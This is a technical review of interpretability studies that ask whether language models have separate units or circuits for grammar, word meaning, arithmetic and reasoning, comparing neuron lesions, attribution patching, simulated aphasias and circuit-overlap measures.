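The same method gave mixed results for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. If these units were specialised, removing them should do more harm on harder mathematics questions, which happened in three of ten models. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing these units had the expected effect in four of ten models. The researchers tested each set of units on only one benchmark, and the social comparison used only ten stories of each kind, so the failures may be due to weak tests as much as to a lack of specialised units.

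### The outlier objection

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that the lesions may not have targeted language specifically. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for differences in activation is likely to pick out these outliers, and models depend on them so heavily that storing their values less precisely ruins performance. Setting them to zero would damage everything the model does, including its language.

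The comparison with random units does little to address this. A random 1 per cent of units has a 1 per cent chance of including any particular outlier, so random lesions would look harmless even if outliers caused all the damage from targeted lesions. Using residual-stream coordinates may also make the problem worse. Each layer adds to the stream, so a coordinate that is very large after one layer will usually still be large after the next, and the localizer can select it many times.

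The objection applies less to how the units are chosen, because a unit's t-value doesn't depend on the scale of its activations. Suppose one unit averages 5 on sentences and 4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2. Its t-value is about 5.5. A unit with activations 20 times larger would average 100 and 80, with a standard deviation of 40, and have the same t-value. An outlier is therefore selected only if it reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words. But that is quite possible, and removing a few outliers might be enough to wreck the model. A fairer control would remove random units with similarly large activations, or replace the selected units' activations with their averages instead of zero.

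### Units for points of grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) partly answer the objection in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which applies the same localizer to a narrower question. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In each of seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they found the 1 per cent of residual-stream units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each point.

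The researchers tested whether the localizer was just picking out the largest units, which it should find whatever the contrast. They made a sham contrast by randomly labelling half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". Two halves of the sham data shared 1.03 per cent of their selected units, almost exactly the 1 per cent expected by chance, compared with 63 to 95 per cent for the real data, depending on the point of grammar.

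This shows that the localizer doesn't select outliers regardless of its input, but it could still select an outlier that responds to grammatical errors among many other things. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced activations with their means, and targeted lesions still did more harm than random ones. In the main experiment, which replaced activations with zeros, removing the units for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop from targeted lesions ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. In that Gemma model, a single unit was in the top 1 per cent for 52 of the 67 points of grammar, so it would be worth checking whether that unit is an outlier.

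Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared which units different points of grammar share. They looked at three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a pronoun and what it refers to ("Katherine can't help herself"). Each kind shared 15 to 23 per cent of its selected units with the other two kinds, and only 6 to 8 per cent with grammar that doesn't involve agreement. Most other traditional categories were much less coherent. For example, different rules about quantifiers shared fewer units with one another than with unrelated rules. The researchers conclude that models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category for them.

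The pattern was similar in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, language pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement.

To compare agreement with meaning, the researchers also replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because this overlap is somewhat smaller than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But it is also larger than the 6 to 8 per cent overlap between the agreement units and the units for the rest of grammar, so the result is only weak support for a division between syntax and meaning.

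These overlaps concern which units respond to each point of grammar. The lesions show that models need some of the units for the point of grammar used to select them, but the main experiments don't test whether removing the units for one kind of agreement impairs another. The units respond differently to correct and incorrect sentences, but this difference is measured at the end of the sentence, so some units may respond to the error in "The keys on the cabinet is" without helping the model choose "are".

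### Attribution patching on 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han and colleagues, comes closest to a test of separation. It covers six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain:

- Language has 8 tasks, including agreement, plurals of invented words, and completing "sapphires, and other" with "gems".
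- Formal reasoning has 20, covering arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning has 9, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning has 9, such as how someone feels after winning a competition.

The researchers note that nobody has tested many of these exact tasks in a brain scanner, so the grouping is partly a well-motivated guess.

Every task consists of minimal pairs, each with an original ("The keys on the table") and an alternative ("The key on the table"). The researchers wanted to know how much each neuron inside the MLPs contributes to the difference in the answers. Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run for each neuron, and one of the smaller models has 1.77 million of them. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each input and one backward pass to compute the slopes:

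attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × slope

The slope is how fast the preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 1.0 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for "are" over "is". Its attribution is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with the same activations but a slope of zero has an attribution of zero, because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb. A neuron that stays at 5.0 for both inputs also has an attribution of zero, even if it is essential to the model. The estimate assumes a constant slope. If the effect levels off once the activation reaches 1.5, the true contribution is only 0.1.

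The researchers computed these scores at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the model with 1.77 million neurons, each set has 1,769 neurons, so an overlap of 12.9 per cent is about 404 shared neurons and an overlap of 3.0 per cent is about 103. Two random sets would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would produce.

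To test whether one task needs the neurons used for another, the researchers altered the neurons for one task while the model did the other. For example, while the model solved 86 + 15, they could give the agreement neurons the values they would have had on 86 + 16. Across all pairs of different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

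| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from neurons of the same domain | Loss this domain's neurons cause elsewhere | Loss other domains' neurons cause here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 | 3.7 |

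Language is clearly the most separate domain. Altering its neurons lowers performance on other language tasks by 20.4 points and has almost no effect on tasks in other domains. The reverse holds for the other domains' neurons, which makes this a double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where neither ablation comparison was statistically significant.

The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning. That domain has 20 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, and some of its tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. Weighting each domain equally would lower the average to about 19 points, which is still far more than the effect across domains.

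### Do shared words explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons because their prompts use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for example, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues checked this by automatically sorting the tasks into four groups, using either neuron overlap or prompt similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with the best measure of meaning, a network that compares whole sentences, and 0.12 with simple word counts.

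They also used a regression to test whether being in the same domain predicts neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with every measure of similarity, though the effect was much smaller when similarity was measured with the sentence network (0.14) than with word counts (0.38). Similarity of meaning therefore seems to explain some but not all of the pattern.

These controls may miss similarities in format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt, with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks also give two worked examples. Zhou and colleagues found that, in mixture-of-experts models, the format of a question strongly affected which neurons were active. A shared format could raise the overlap among physical tasks, and might partly explain why they have the highest overlap with other domains.

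Another check used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a language pair right 77 per cent of the time, but only 3, 5 and 9 per cent of the time for formal, physical and social pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and the model scored lower because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. The same analysis separated language from the three kinds of reasoning in this model, but did not separate those three from one another. If the prompts alone produced the separation between kinds of reasoning, it should have appeared in GPT-2 small as well.

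This is a useful control, but besides failing at the tasks, GPT-2 small is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Comparing versions of one large model from early and late in training would show more clearly whether the neurons separate as the model learns to reason.

### How separate are the neurons?

The neurons with the strongest effects are quite specialised, but the many weaker ones are much less so. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times overlap across domains for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Some of this drop occurs because larger sets overlap more by chance, but the lesions followed the same trend. In one model, altering the top 5 per cent lowered performance by 43 points within domains and 17 points across them.

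Han and colleagues altered language neurons with almost no effect on reasoning, which also appears to conflict with the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models couldn't do anything after losing their language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units in the residual stream, while Han and colleagues chose MLP neurons. More importantly, the two studies removed different information. When the model solves 86 + 15 with its language neurons set to their values from 86 + 16, those neurons can still do any processing that reading both problems requires. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons don't carry the difference between 15 and 16, but not that the model could do the sum without them.

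A further experiment reduces this worry for at least one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Setting the same language neurons to zero lowered scores on other language tasks by 8.5 points, but on tasks in other domains by only 0.7. This is also a good reply to the outlier objection for these neurons, because zeroing outliers should have harmed performance on all the tasks. After a larger lesion, to the top 5 per cent of language neurons, the model answered a question about old rubber bands with broken grammar but correct physics. Zeroing its physical-reasoning neurons instead left the grammar intact but made the physics wrong. This example covers only one question, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

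Han and colleagues suggest that models separate abilities to prevent interference. If one set of neurons handled both grammar and physics, their signals could corrupt each other when a sentence involves both, and learning about one could overwrite what the model knows about the other. This is plausible, but none of the experiments test it.

These results also don't separate syntax from meaning. Agreement and "sapphires, and other gems" both count as language, while choosing "rusty" over "sleepy" might count as physical reasoning or as word meaning. If choosing "rusty" involves reasoning about metal, the results give some reason to expect that it and "are" depend on different neurons, but they give little reason if the choice only depends on which words go together. Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits and found little overlap even between grammatical tasks.

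### Giving models aphasia

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, and its varieties look like a natural test for modules. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and ungrammatically but understand speech relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If lesions to a language model produced the same two patterns, that would suggest that both systems handle grammar and meaning with partly separate parts.

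In early results, the 2025 preprint *Emergent modularity in large language models* found it fairly easy to imitate the semantic problems of Wernicke's aphasia by damaging parts of a model, but harder to imitate the grammatical problems of Broca's aphasia.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary model, OLMo, with a mixture-of-experts version, OLMoE. They trained copies of each on transcripts of patients with one of two types of aphasia, and noted which parts contributed most to that training. They then disabled those parts in the original models, up to 2 per cent of the total, which is about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. They tested the lesioned models on a text version of a standard clinical test, scored out of 100.

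Targeted lesions lowered the scores more than random ones, so the models depended on the selected parts. In the ordinary model, the parts linked to the two types of aphasia mattered for similar points of grammar, and the two lesions eventually did similar damage. In OLMoE, the two sets of parts differed more, and the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion.

This is limited evidence of separation. The clinical score adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a lower total after one lesion may only mean that the lesion did more damage, and the result is not a double dissociation. The method also selects parts of the model indirectly, by finding those that change most when it learns to imitate a patient, and removing those parts may not make the model talk like one.

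*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a closer match on a narrower task, naming pictures. Different kinds of damage to a model that can process images led to different kinds of error, and some lesions reproduced the full error profile of an individual stroke survivor. The main exception was *formal paraphasias*, real words that sound like the right one, which were much rarer in the model than in the patients who mostly make such errors. Because there are many possible lesions to choose from, matching a patient's profile doesn't necessarily mean that the model and the patient have lost the same function.

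In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by looking at individual symptoms. They used five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, either one of the four attention matrices or one of the three MLP matrices. They collected 112,426 outputs and had another language model check them for clinical symptoms. They also scored texts from a database of speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

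All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions:

| | Lesioned models | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Trouble finding words | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Repeating in a loop | 43.4% | 10.9% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller sample that speech specialists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with 3 pairs in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Always choosing the most probable next word causes some of the looping, but the researchers also found large differences in the other symptoms.

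When Roll and colleagues deliberately looked for similarities to types of aphasia, they did find that some lesions resembled certain types more than others. They conclude that the classical patterns depend on how the human brain is organised, and that damaging another system that uses language won't necessarily produce them. A model's failure to show Broca's aphasia is therefore poor evidence that it lacks modules, since its modules could divide language differently from the brain's.

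The lesions did reveal some organisation. Damage to the MLP produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text more often than damage to attention did, although the two profiles differed by only a few percentage points. Syntactic and semantic symptoms both came mainly from damage to the first half of the layers, while problems resembling hesitation or slips of sound peaked when the damage was about 60 per cent of the way through. Depth therefore separated grammar and meaning from fluency more clearly than it separated grammar from meaning. Each lesion affected a whole matrix, which must serve many functions, so the study tests what a model needs its large components for but provides little evidence about whether smaller groups of units inside them are specialised.

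### What choosing units assumes

Looking for modules among units assumes that the network's functions line up with its coordinates. Suppose number is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, plausibility is +1 for things that rust and −1 for things that sleep, and a model stores them in two units:

unit 1 = number + plausibility
unit 2 = number − plausibility

Both units carry number and plausibility, so the two functions overlap by 100 per cent. But raising or lowering both units' activations by the same amount changes number without changing plausibility. A study of individual units would miss this separation.

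The assumption is riskier for the residual stream, since rotating the stream can leave the output unchanged but would make the localizer select different units. This affects the studies by AlKhamissi and colleagues and by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that other coordinates might reveal structure they missed. Outliers suggest that training treats some coordinates of the stream specially, so the units may not be arbitrary in practice. The MLP neurons that Han and colleagues used are a safer choice, because rotating them would generally change the output.

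Ranking units always produces a top 0.1 per cent, even in a network with no specialised neurons, so treating the top-ranked units as specialised is a further assumption. Suppose two tasks depend equally on the same 20,000 neurons, and incidental differences in wording decide which 1,769 rank highest for each. The two sets would share about 156 neurons, an overlap of under 5 per cent, which is close to what Han and colleagues found between different domains. Lesions can distinguish this case from real specialisation, because if both tasks used the same 20,000 neurons, removing either set would harm both tasks about equally.

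## Do language models use different circuits for different abilities?

A list of important neurons doesn't show how the neurons are connected, so two tasks could use the same neurons but send different signals between them. The list also shows what the model needs for a task, but not what would be enough to perform it. Researchers try to address both problems by looking for a *circuit*, a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that is enough to produce its behaviour on a task.

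### How to find a circuit

Researchers start by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each component reads the sum of what all earlier components have added to the residual stream, so there is an edge from every component to every later one. A model with 1,000 components has up to about 500,000 edges. Each edge carries one term of the sum that the later component reads, and a researcher can replace that term without changing the others.

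The method also needs a set of minimal pairs. For agreement, Hanna and colleagues use a *clean* input such as "The keys on the cabinet" and a *corrupted* one such as "The key on the cabinet". The model's score is its probability for plural verbs minus its probability for singular verbs, so the score should be high on the clean input and negative on the corrupted one.

*Edge attribution patching* then estimates how much each edge matters, much as attribution patching does for neurons:

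effect of the edge from u to v ≈ (output of u on clean − output of u on corrupted) · slope of the score at the input of v

Both factors are vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If the difference in u's output is (2, 0, −1) and the slopes are (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), the estimate is 0.2 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.1, so this edge works slightly against "are".

As with neurons, the estimate goes wrong when an effect levels off. Take the earlier signal that rises from 1 on "key" to 3 on "keys" but adds 0.2 per unit only up to 1.5, for a true effect of 0.1. At the clean input its slope is zero, so the edge that carries it would drop out of the circuit. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the slope over T points on a straight line from the corrupted input x′ to the clean input x:

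score of the edge = (output of u on x − output of u on x′) · (1/T) Σ slope at x′ + (k/T)(x − x′), for k = 0, 1, …, T − 1

With T = 5, and assuming the signal rises evenly along the line, the method measures the slope where the signal is 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6. The slopes are 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.08, so the score is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. This is still too high, but the method no longer misses the edge, and the score approaches 0.1 with more points.

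Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that edges working against the right answer count too, and keep the top n. To test whether these are enough, they run the model on the clean input while every edge outside the circuit carries its signal from the corrupted input. The result is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on corrupted) / (score on clean − score on corrupted)

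Hanna and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with the invented word "trult". The full model's preference for "trults" over "trult" is 3.51 when the sentence calls for the plural and −2.41 when it calls for the singular. With only the circuit's edges clean, the preference for the plural is 3.29, so faithfulness is (3.29 + 2.41) / (3.51 + 2.41) = 0.96. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that reduce the preference for the right answer.

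They take the smallest n that gives a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. Faithfulness rises quickly as the strongest edges are added and slowly after that, so reaching 100 per cent would mean adding many weak edges. The resulting circuits contain between 0.4 and 4.75 per cent of a model's edges on average, depending on the task.

A circuit this small is enough to distinguish "keys" from "key", but only when the rest of the model works as usual. The edges outside the circuit carry signals from the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". That prompt also contains a preposition and "cabinet", and also needs a verb, so those edges still carry this information.

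### Shared parts and shared function

The simplest way to compare two circuits is by their overlap, also called *intersection over union*. This is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Suppose an agreement circuit has 100 edges, a pronoun circuit has 150, and they share 25. There are 100 + 150 − 25 = 225 distinct edges in total, so the overlap is 25/225 ≈ 0.11.

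This overlap is much larger than chance would give, even though it looks low. If the model has 10,000 edges, a random set of 150 will include on average 1.5 of the 100 agreement edges, for an overlap of 1.5/248.5 = 0.006. This baseline is slightly too low, because real circuits consist of complete paths from the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore also built dummy circuits by giving edges random scores and removing dead ends. Most of these overlapped with the real circuits by less than 0.02.

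Even very similar tasks seldom have an overlap near 1. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. When they rephrased it as a price range or a rising sequence of numbers, the circuits overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. An overlap of 0.11, though well above chance, is therefore much lower than one would expect for two versions of the same task.

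The alternative is *cross-task faithfulness*. The researcher takes the list of edges in the pronoun circuit and runs the model on the agreement task, keeping the clean signals on those edges and replacing the signals on all other edges with ones from corrupted agreement sentences. If the pronoun circuit restores 60 per cent of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, its faithfulness on agreement is 0.6.

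Either measure can be high when the other is low. Suppose agreement depends on a chain of ten essential edges. Another circuit of ten edges that contains nine of them has an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, but may be unable to produce "are" because the chain is broken. Conversely, two circuits could share one strong route but differ in a hundred weak edges, giving them low overlap and high cross-task faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* reports a real case of the first kind. Two variants of a task about which entity goes with which property had circuits with an overlap of 0.46, but one circuit recovered only 39 per cent of performance on the other variant, compared with 93 per cent for that variant's own circuit.

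Overlap measures shared parts, so it bears on anatomical modularity. Cross-task faithfulness measures shared function, since it shows whether the edges that do one task can also do the other, so it comes closer to testing processing modularity. It still falls short of testing separate modifiability, because nobody changes one process and checks whether the other stays the same. It also depends on which edges are in the circuit, but each edge counts by how much it contributes, whereas overlap counts every edge equally.

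### Grammar and everything else

Hanna and colleagues applied both measures to the distinction that Mahowald and colleagues drew in 2024 between *formal* and *functional* linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar and the meanings of words. Functional competence is the ability to do things with language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. According to this view, the human brain's language network supports formal competence, and other networks support functional competence.

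The researchers found circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples of each task. The five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of"), and forming the plural or singular of invented words. The five functional tasks were working out who received something, keeping track of which object is in which box, recalling the colour of an object, giving a later year, and naming a country's capital. They also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country.

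The formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If models had a unified formal network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. Automatic clustering by patterns of overlap grouped the task about years with grammar, and naming categories with the tasks about boxes and colours.

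The raw overlaps understate how much the formal circuits have in common, because a small circuit can't have a high overlap with a large one. The agreement circuit has 0.71 per cent of the edges on average, and the circuit for naming categories has 4.75 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be 0.71/4.75, or 0.15. Across all pairs, the median ceiling calculated from average sizes is about 0.33 for two formal tasks and 0.46 for a formal and a functional task. Relative to these ceilings, the measured overlap of 0.15 between formal tasks is a good deal higher than the 0.11 between formal and functional tasks, though the formal circuits are still far from being a single network that serves all of grammar.

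Some of the overlap between formal and functional circuits comes from general-purpose components. Every circuit included every MLP in the model, and 69 per cent of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another. These edges were spread over the whole depth of the model, so they do more than process the input words in the early layers. Removing them from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

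Another possible cause is that the functional tasks were written in English, so the model had to process the grammar of a question before answering it. To check this, Hanna and colleagues wrote versions with almost no language, such as "1842 < 18" for the task about years. In Llama-3 8B, the only model tested this way, the circuits for these versions overlapped with the formal circuits about as much as the circuits for the English versions did.

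By contrast, cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other between the two groups. Automatic grouping based on this measure put all five formal tasks together and apart from the functional ones. It did the same when the researchers used whole components or single coordinates instead of edges, and when they raised the threshold from 85 to 90 per cent.

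The grouping is consistent, but the effect is small. A median of 0.11 means that the typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. This fits Hanna and colleagues' conclusion that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms and that each task uses some of them.

They also consider whether cross-task faithfulness could be evidence against modules. If two different circuits can each perform the same task, neither is necessary for it, and some definitions require a module to be necessary for its function. This is a good objection to the idea that each point of grammar has its own module, but a weaker objection to a division between grammar and other abilities. If a model had several interchangeable circuits for producing "are", and none of them helped it recall capital cities, they would still be separate from whatever recalls capital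 cities.

### Language and arithmetic

A weakness of this comparison is that the tasks differ in their words and instructions as well as in the ability they require. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared only language and arithmetic, and tried to vary one thing at a time. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main analysis, each circuit is the top 2.5 per cent of edges, regardless of how faithful the circuit is.

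They set the same arithmetic problems in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") to control for vocabulary. To control for the input, they had the model spell out the same expressions instead of calculating them. They added two parsing tasks because linguists have long noted that sentences and formulas both have parts nested inside other parts. In one, the model names the first term to calculate in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5". In the other, it finds the head word of the lowest constituent of a short sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study".

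The table gives the faithfulness of some of the circuits in Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the model performed using that circuit.

| Circuit | Calculating | Spelling out | Parsing sums | Parsing sentences | Agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
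| Parsing sums | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The vocabulary control showed that what these circuits do doesn't depend on whether the model reads "2" or "two". On sums in words, the circuit for sums in digits recovered 0.53, compared with 0.57 for the task's own circuit. On sums in digits, the circuit for sums in words recovered 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the task's own circuit.

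The control for instructions is less clear. The calculating circuit recovered only 0.40 on spelling out, but the spelling circuit recovered 0.48 on calculating, four-fifths of the calculating circuit's own score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the spelling circuit contained surplus edges, since spelling out needs fewer than 2.5 per cent of edges. When they used the smallest circuit that reached 85 per cent faithfulness on each task, less of the ability transferred. But this also made the spelling circuit smaller, and a smaller circuit will usually do worse on other tasks whether or not the edges it lost were surplus.

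The main result is a separation between arithmetic and language, but only in one direction. The calculating circuit recovered almost nothing on agreement or categories, but the agreement and category circuits recovered 0.24 and 0.29 on calculating, or 40 to 48 per cent of what calculating's own circuit recovered. The other two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B show a similar asymmetry. Gemma-2-2B is the only model in which the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories all recovered less than 0.1 on calculating. One explanation is that the language circuits include general-purpose edges that arithmetic also needs, whereas agreement needs something more specific that the calculating circuit lacks.

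The circuit for parsing sums recovered 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for parsing sentences recovered 0.18 on sums. Kisako and colleagues infer that models have no clear common circuit for these two kinds of nested structure, and suggest that models may not do arithmetic by parsing the expression step by step.

The sentence task, though, probably doesn't measure how a model parses. It requires an answer in a linguist's vocabulary, and most people who understand "many students study" could not say what its lowest constituent is. The task's circuit was useless for agreement, at −0.03, but recovered 0.47 on spelling out formulas. The sentence and formula tasks both include an explicit instruction and have an answer that the model can take from the prompt, and these features may matter more to the circuit than the subject does. The task of parsing sums also has a problem, because the main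 analysis scored only the first token of the answer, and the agreement circuit did nearly as well on that measure as the calculating circuit. When the researchers scored the whole answer, the agreement circuit did worse.

The agreement task tests syntax and the category task tests word meaning, so comparing them comes closest to the rusty keys example. In Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit recovered 0.25 on categories and the category circuit recovered 0.07 on agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agreement circuit recovered 0.27 on categories and the category circuit recovered 0.56 on agreement. Neither circuit can replace the other, but which one works better on the other's task depends on the model, so these results don't support a fixed division between syntax and meaning.

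### Why do neurons look more separate than edges?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the neuron study by Han and colleagues, found a sharp division between language and other abilities, and Hanna and colleagues found hardly any when they compared edges. Setting the overlaps side by side shows where the disagreement lies:

| | Two language tasks | A language task and another task |
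|---|---|---|
| Neurons (Han and colleagues, mean) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edges (Hanna and colleagues, median) | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The neuron study and the edge study differ in how much language tasks overlap with other tasks. Language tasks don't overlap more with one another in the neuron study, and if anything they overlap less. The question is therefore why edges overlap so much more than neurons across abilities.

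The results probably differ partly because the researchers selected different numbers of parts. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, while a circuit has to be large enough to perform the task, which brings in weaker and more general parts. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to the top 5 per cent, the average overlap was 0.14 within domains and 0.10 across them, almost the same as the 0.15 and 0.11 for edges. The match is partly luck, because 5 per cent of neurons is not equivalent to 5 per cent of edges, but the result shows that a looser threshold alone can produce this pattern.

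How separate two circuits appear also depends on the size of the units. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as one node. If agreement and arithmetic use different neurons in the tenth layer's MLP, but both send their results to the eleventh layer's, the two circuits still share an edge. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole heads and MLPs with circuits made of single MLP neurons, using the same models and the same six tasks, which included addition, logic and school science questions. They removed each circuit and measured how much more this harmed its own task than removing the other tasks' circuits did. With EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 percentage points for whole components and 29.4 points for neurons.

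This is the best evidence that the choice of unit explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the unit. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each example and kept the parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. Recurring components made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit, while recurring neurons made up only 3.9 per cent. The neuron circuits were therefore a much smaller fraction of the model, and this strict selection may account for some of their specificity.

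The low figure for neurons also raises a doubt about the neuron study. If a model had a fixed set of neurons for addition, most of them should take part in most additions. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task, so a neuron that mattered a great deal in a minority of examples could still rank highly. They could use the scores they already have to check whether their top 0.1 per cent of neurons recur more reliably.

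Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with "neurons" and still found little overlap among formal tasks. But they used "neurons" to mean coordinates of a component's output, not the hidden units inside an MLP, and these circuits contained 12 to 40 per cent of all the coordinates. The result therefore has little bearing on the units that Han and colleagues studied.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Han and colleagues used models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, at least three times as large as any that Hanna and colleagues used. But modularity didn't rise steadily with size within that range. Overlap within domains was 3.5 times the overlap across domains in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 times in a 32-billion-parameter model and 4.3 times in the largest. Li and Subramani found task-specific neurons in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, so that kind of specificity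 doesn't require a large model.

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference for functional tasks. Han and colleagues object that the "functional" category combines abilities that depend on different brain networks. The edge results support this, since the three tasks about tracking a situation had an average overlap of 0.27, against a median of 0.11 for all functional tasks. Narrower groups would have looked more coherent. The choice of tasks can't explain why the formal circuits shared so much with the others, because both studies classified nearly the same abilities as language, including agreement, categories and invented plurals.

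Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, whereas a circuit has to run from the input to the output. If different abilities use the same components to collect information from earlier words but separate components to turn it into an answer, scoring only the last token will mostly pick out the separate ones.

The overlap between circuits may depend as much on the method for scoring parts as on the tasks. Li and Subramani also found circuits with relevance patching, which replaces the slope used in EAP-IG with a different measure of how much each part contributes. For whole components, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Because overlap figures depend on the method as well as the model, comparing figures from different methods is risky.

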